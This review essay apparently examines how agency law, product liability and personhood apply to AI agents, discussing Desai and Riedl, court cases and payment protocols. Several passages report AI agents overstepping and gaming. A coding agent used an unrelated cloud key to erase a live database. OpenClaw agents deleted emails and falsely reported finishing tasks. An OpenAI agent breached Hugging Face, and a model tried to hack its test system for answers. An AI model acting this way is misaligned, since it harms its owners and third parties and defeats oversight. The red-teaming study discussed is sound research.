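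Mik (2026), in *A Warning on Agentic AI*, a review of that article, quotes her warning that "drawing selectively on agency law" for analogies can detach legal terms from their meaning. She is addressing the general confusion over the word "agent", but the warning also bears on Desai and Riedl. They agree with her that software can't be a legal agent, but they take loyalty from agency law without the consent, liability and assets that go with it. They would reply that they are writing a specification for engineers, not a rule for courts. That defence holds as long as nobody mistakes a model trained to be "loyal" for one that owes its user a duty.

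DeMott also gives a practical reason to keep software out of the category. The law generally treats a principal as knowing the material facts the agent knows. If that rule applied to software, a traveller whose AI agent had opened a page listing a fare as non-refundable might count as having known this.

She does see a use for apparent authority, the rule that binds a principal whose conduct leads a third party to reasonably believe that an agent has authority. Courts could use it to hold a company responsible for a tool it presents to the public as able to act on its behalf. Mik doubts that they need it. If the software is a tool, whoever uses it is responsible anyway, and a customer dealing with a shop's bot may not think of the bot and the shop as two parties. The tribunal in the Air Canada case took much the same view.

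Desai and Riedl respond most directly to Kolt, who thanks Desai for comments. Kolt agrees with them that the usual ways of controlling human agents work badly on software, and adds that people can't easily monitor a program that works at superhuman speed. Kolt also argues that programming it to care about its own money would create the conflicts of interest that agency law tries to prevent. Kolt concludes that AI agents need new technical and legal infrastructure, built around inclusivity, visibility and liability.

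Desai and Riedl reply in their footnotes that Kolt neglects third parties, judges software by remedies designed for people, and either overlooks existing technical solutions or gives engineers nothing concrete to build. The last complaint is too harsh, at least on loyalty. Kolt discusses, among other options, a rebuttable presumption of disloyalty, which would require an agent to explain how its actions served the user. Someone would then have to justify the $350 record player even if the buyer had not discovered the cheaper one. The presumption is more specific than an instruction to train for loyalty, and it doesn't depend on the company's goodwill.

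Christina Lee's *AI Agents' Shadow Principals* (2025) also points to goodwill as a difficulty, though its argument is about agency law in general. Lee's "shadow principals" are the developers who design and market an agent and keep influencing what it does while it supposedly acts for the user. Agency law has no adequate category for them. Lee wants to adapt the law rather than abandon it. According to The Regulatory Review's round-up *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), this means reworking fiduciary duties such as loyalty to take account of developers. The round-up also covers Desai and Riedl's article.

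Lee's analysis exposes a weakness in Desai and Riedl's remedy. They ask developers to train loyalty into the agent, but in the commission example the company behind the agent has the conflict of interest. They expect lawsuits and regulators to pressure such companies. That may work on Amazon or Google, but a small shopping service that depends on commissions has less reason to fear regulators and would lose more if its agent were loyal.

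Cheong and colleagues cite the conference paper as part of a growing body of work that "reaches for agency law to govern AI systems". They find the analogy "harder to sustain on closer inspection". Agency law assumes one principal and one agent, but the company that trains a model, the company that runs it, the developer who builds the product and the user all shape what an AI agent does. The agent's loyalty can't be undivided when the user can't see most of these influences.

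Riedl and Desai agree with much of this. They also warn against equating software with human agents, and they accept that penalties don't deter a program. The main disagreement is over whether training can supply something close enough to loyalty. *Agents Aren't Agents*, an anonymous conference submission that argues along similar lines, adds that a model with undivided loyalty to its user would become a "henchman" that carries out illegal orders. Riedl and Desai had already made an exception for actions that violate the law. Under their rule, an agent would side with its user in ordinary commercial conflicts, where the user and the developer want different things and both are legal.

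It is simpler to treat the company using the software as the legal agent than the software itself. *Agents Aren't Agents* gives the example of an imaginary literary agency, LitAI, that uses software to pitch authors' books to publishers. The author's agent is LitAI, a company that can make contracts and pay damages, and the software is just a tool it uses.

In *Mobley v. Workday*, an American court accepted a similar idea in a different setting. Derek Mobley, a job applicant, sued Workday, whose software screens applications for employers, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability. In July 2024, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, let the case proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated rejecting or advancing candidates to it. Under federal discrimination law, an employer's agent can be liable as well as the employer. Lin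 was deciding only whether Mobley had a valid claim, not whether Workday had discriminated. The alleged agent was Workday itself, and the ruling gave its software no legal status.

Mobley was an outsider, not Workday's client, so the case offers little guidance on loyalty. But a court could apply the same distinction to the record player example and treat the company that offers a personal shopping agent as the buyer's agent. The secret commission would then be the company's own breach of duty. The contract would probably be the main obstacle. As *Agents Aren't Agents* points out, parties can modify agency duties by agreement, and providers often use their terms of service to cap liability and send disputes to arbitration.

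## 2025 and 2026: courts, laws and incidents test the argument

### Amazon tries to shut an agent out

Desai and Riedl argue that an AI agent can't buy anything unless the seller cooperates. Amazon tried to refuse purchases made through Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity. Comet's optional agent, the Assistant, can shop on Amazon through the user's own account. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, accusing it of covertly entering customer accounts and disguising its agent as a human visitor. Perplexity responded that Amazon wanted to suppress a competitor that threatened its advertising and upselling.

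Amazon won at first. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that on 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, by entering Amazon's systems after Amazon had told it to stop. She barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon and ordered the company to destroy the data they had collected. The appeals court suspended her order during the appeal.

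Desai and Riedl cite this injunction as an example of a service turning away requests it doesn't want. They add that whether Amazon eventually wins matters less than the fact that websites will want to know when an agent is visiting. But the result matters a good deal to their argument, because a seller can't threaten an agent with "ecommerce ex-communication" if it can't keep the agent out.

On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, threw out the injunction. Rijo (2026) sets out the reasoning in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*. The hacking law applies to whoever intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. The judges read "whoever" to mean a person and considered the Assistant a tool. Comet runs on the user's computer and requests pages from Amazon like any other browser. The Assistant sends screenshots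 of those pages to Perplexity's servers and gets navigation instructions back, but the servers never contact Amazon's. The judges concluded that the user accesses Amazon, with the Assistant's help. Amazon's claim under California's hacking law failed for the same reason.

The ruling supports Desai and Riedl's view of AI agents, because a federal appeals court treated one as a tool and decided the case without giving the software any legal status. But under the same reasoning, sellers lose one legal way to stop agents that run on a shopper's machine. Amazon can still set rules in its terms of service and try to block the Assistant technically, but the Assistant is hard to recognise when it uses a customer's browser and login. The disclosure that Desai and Riedl want developers to train into agents would make it easier to recognise, which gives a company like Perplexity a reason not to provide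 that disclosure.

Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) describes the question as one of first impression and ties the answer to "the facts presented". An agent that contacted Amazon from its maker's servers might not get the same result. The judges decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win, and they sent the case back to the lower court. Amazon tried again, but the appeals court left its ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

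Desai and Riedl want the companies behind AI agents to be responsible for them, but calling the agent a tool does not guarantee this. If Marla is the one accessing a shop whenever her agent opens a page, a shop with a complaint may pursue her instead of the company that built the agent.

### Permission to pay, and agents that don't need it

Payment companies have begun to distinguish a valid card from permission to make a purchase. Mastercard's Agent Pay, announced in April 2025, registers agents and gives them payment tokens to use in place of the customer's card number. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced that September, has users sign digital "mandates" recording what an agent may buy and on what terms, which can include a maximum price. If Marla's mandate were capped at $100, a payment system would have grounds to refuse the $9,000 book even if her credit limit was $10,000. A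 mandate is closer than a credit check to what agency law means by authority. But it only helps with purchases that go through such a system, and Operator bought Fowler's eggs with a card he had already saved on Instacart.

OpenClaw is harder to contain, and Desai and Riedl concede that it gets around the API barrier. It can type commands into the terminal, which passes them straight to the operating system, so it can delete files or write and run new programs. Desai and Riedl report that it had two million weekly users before OpenAI bought it. They also describe how an OpenClaw agent ignored the instructions of a security researcher at Meta and deleted her emails.

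Authentication is the main technical barrier left, and *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an incident in which it failed. In late April 2026, a coding agent was working in a test environment at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. When its own credentials caused a problem, the agent took a key to PocketOS's cloud hosting from a file unrelated to its task and used it to erase the storage holding the live database. Authentication didn't stop the agent because the key was valid. Nobody at PocketOS had asked for the deletion, and no attacker was involved.

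### Does it take a malicious user?

Desai and Riedl rely on value alignment to make rogue acts unlikely unless someone tries to cause them. They took some reassurance from *Agents of Chaos* (2026), an OpenClaw experiment by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, because they read it as showing that malicious users started every malicious act.

The experiment used six agents, four running on the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 and two on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine and could use email and the chat service Discord. The agents could run commands without restriction and rewrite their own operating instructions. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with them under "benign and adversarial conditions" and were encouraged to try to break them.

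Shapira and colleagues describe eleven cases in which agents failed. Agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, disclosed sensitive information, ran destructive commands and wasted computing resources in loops. They also passed unsafe practices on to one another. In several cases an agent reported finishing a task when it hadn't. In five other cases agents mostly held firm, for example by refusing to help fake an email.

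Desai and Riedl may well be right about who started the malicious acts, but that result was likely because the study recruited people to attack the agents. The agents also did very little on their own. Shapira and colleagues found that they kept asking for detailed instructions even when told to act autonomously, and that the timers meant to wake them often failed. Because there were so few unprompted acts of any kind, the absence of unprompted rogue acts is weak evidence.

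It also matters who chose the method. In one case, an agent caught in a dispute over confidential information had no tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its email client without reliably checking that the information was gone. The agent chose this drastic and ineffective response itself, although a person had created the conflict. The case resembles Zittrain's bomb threat example more than a jailbreak, though the damage was much smaller.

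Cases with no malicious user soon followed. In July 2026, one of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, cites a Reuters report that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise it was responsible, by which time Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. OpenAI then disclosed that several other public services had been breached. The agent reportedly took fairly harmless data, the answers to a hacking benchmark. Porcaro also describes a model at the UK's AI Security Institute that faced an impossible test and tried to break into the institute's testing system to find the answers.

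Both cases involved hacking benchmarks, so they are weak evidence of how often a shopping agent would break into anything. They do show that models can go beyond their instructions even when no user wants harm. A human security tester with permission to attack one company's mock network would have no authority to attack another company's real one. Desai and Riedl include this kind of overreach in their list of harms from agency law. Their barriers against it are weaker than they thought, because passwords give little protection against a model that is good at getting past them.

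### Who pays

Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reported in October that the White House wants to rely on lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe. Experts warned that American law may not cover rogue agents, and Congress was drafting bills.

Courts have made some progress on the old question of whether software is a product. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot app Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024. In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, allowed Garcia's product liability claims to proceed. Conway treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in the app itself rather than the ideas and expressions in its conversations. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury decided whether the app was defective.

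A German court went further in June 2026, holding Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejecting the defence that users can check the information for themselves. Schneier's *AI and Liability* (2026) quotes the court, which described the summaries as "above all an expression of Google's business activities". The Canadian tribunal had reasoned similarly about Air Canada's chatbot.

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, stops defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. That would rule out the argument the Canadian tribunal attributed to Air Canada. The law doesn't create liability, so the injured person still has to prove the rest of the case. Srinivasan (2026) objects that the law is written for a simple chain of developer, deployer and user, and doesn't fit systems in which many agents interact. She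 wants lawmakers to require ways of tracing each agent's actions now, before a serious accident forces courts to improvise.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which replaces the 1985 directive that the European Parliament had complained about, is broader. It treats software, including AI, as a product and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Injured people don't have to prove carelessness, and judges can presume a defect where technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove one. But the directive compensates individuals for death, injury, damaged property and lost or corrupted data, not for purely financial loss. It would therefore not compensate the firm whose sales program charged half price, or Fowler for his eggs.

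Some scholars think existing legal principles are adequate. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, finds that AI disrupts liability law less than people commonly assume. An article in Lawfare makes the economic argument that developers are usually best placed to prevent harm, because they choose the training data, design and safeguards, and that they can spread the cost through their prices. This argument would supply the incentive for good engineering that is missing from Desai and Riedl's few sentences on product liability.

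Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, disagrees and proposes three changes to make companies answer for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks. Weil had earlier argued in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that victims have to prove negligence and that the law restricts punitive damages too tightly. He recommended strict liability, which doesn't depend on carelessness, and wider punitive damages, and suggested that legislatures consider compulsory liability insurance.

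In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares advanced AI to dynamite and pet tigers, which are already subject to strict liability. Porcaro also wants strict liability for advanced AI. It would matter in a case like the Hugging Face breach, where a company might otherwise avoid liability by persuading a court that its precautions had been reasonable.

Weil argues for punitive damages because some harms would be too large for anyone to pay for. Suppose running a system carries a one-in-a-million risk of a trillion-dollar disaster. The expected harm is $1 million, but a company worth $10 billion can lose at most $10 billion, so its own expected loss is $10,000. Ordinary compensation therefore gives it far too little reason to be careful. Weil would make up the difference by using punitive damages in smaller cases.

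Ramakrishnan argues that this approach gives developers who fear lawsuits less reason to investigate and disclose what their models might do, even though society depends on them for that information. Ramakrishnan therefore wants government or neutral experts to check the developers' work in advance. Desai and Riedl's safe harbour could reduce this problem by rewarding companies that test, but only if the tests are demanding and someone other than the company sets them.

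The other dispute is about which company should pay. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) lists the model maker, the cloud provider, the company that customised the agent and the user who gave it the task. Open models make it harder to divide liability, since the maker may not know who is using them. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, still sees essential gaps in liability in December 2026, especially for model developers. AB 316 prevents all of these parties from blaming the software, but each can still argue that another is at fault.

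### Agents without owners

Legislators have mostly taken the same position as Desai and Riedl on personhood. Idaho ruled out personhood for AI in 2022, and Utah barred its public bodies from granting or recognising it in 2024. Both laws also cover animals and parts of the natural environment.

The best argument for giving AI agents legal personhood is practical. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Joel Leibo and colleagues (2025) treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that the law can split up to solve particular problems. For example, an agent might keep running on its own funds after the person who started it has died or disappeared, leaving a victim with no identifiable owner to sue. Under maritime law, a claimant can sue a ship itself and have a court seize it when the owner is out of reach. Leibo and colleagues suggest that the law could make an AI agent answerable in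 a similar way, without deciding whether it is conscious.

Desai and Riedl do not discuss ownerless agents, but their argument suggests a reply. An agent needs computing power and access to other services, and someone usually has to open an account and pay for them. The authorities could order the hosting company to shut the agent down and could freeze the agent's money, all without giving the agent rights. The ship analogy supports this reply, since a court can seize a ship without giving it the rights of a person, such as the right to vote, marry or own property.

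The reply is weaker for an agent that runs on scattered private machines and holds cryptocurrency, because there may be no host for a court to give orders to. But personhood wouldn't solve that problem either. A court can arrest a ship because it is a large, valuable object in a harbour, whereas a program can copy itself to another country. Even with a judgment against the program, a plaintiff could collect only from assets the court can reach.

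In *AI Rights for Economic Flourishing*, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2025) expect AI systems that can do most human work. They argue that these systems will contribute more to growth if they can own property and make contracts, much as free workers have historically been more productive than unfree ones. Desai and Riedl mention the paper only in a footnote, as an example of the call to treat software like people. They would probably answer, though this is again an inference, that the comparison assumes software can benefit from wages. They regard a model's training reward as a number that involves no feeling, and giving a shopping agent a bank account doesn't make it search harder. That answer works for the agents they describe, but it would be less convincing for a future system that could use money to pursue lasting goals of its own, whether or not it felt anything.
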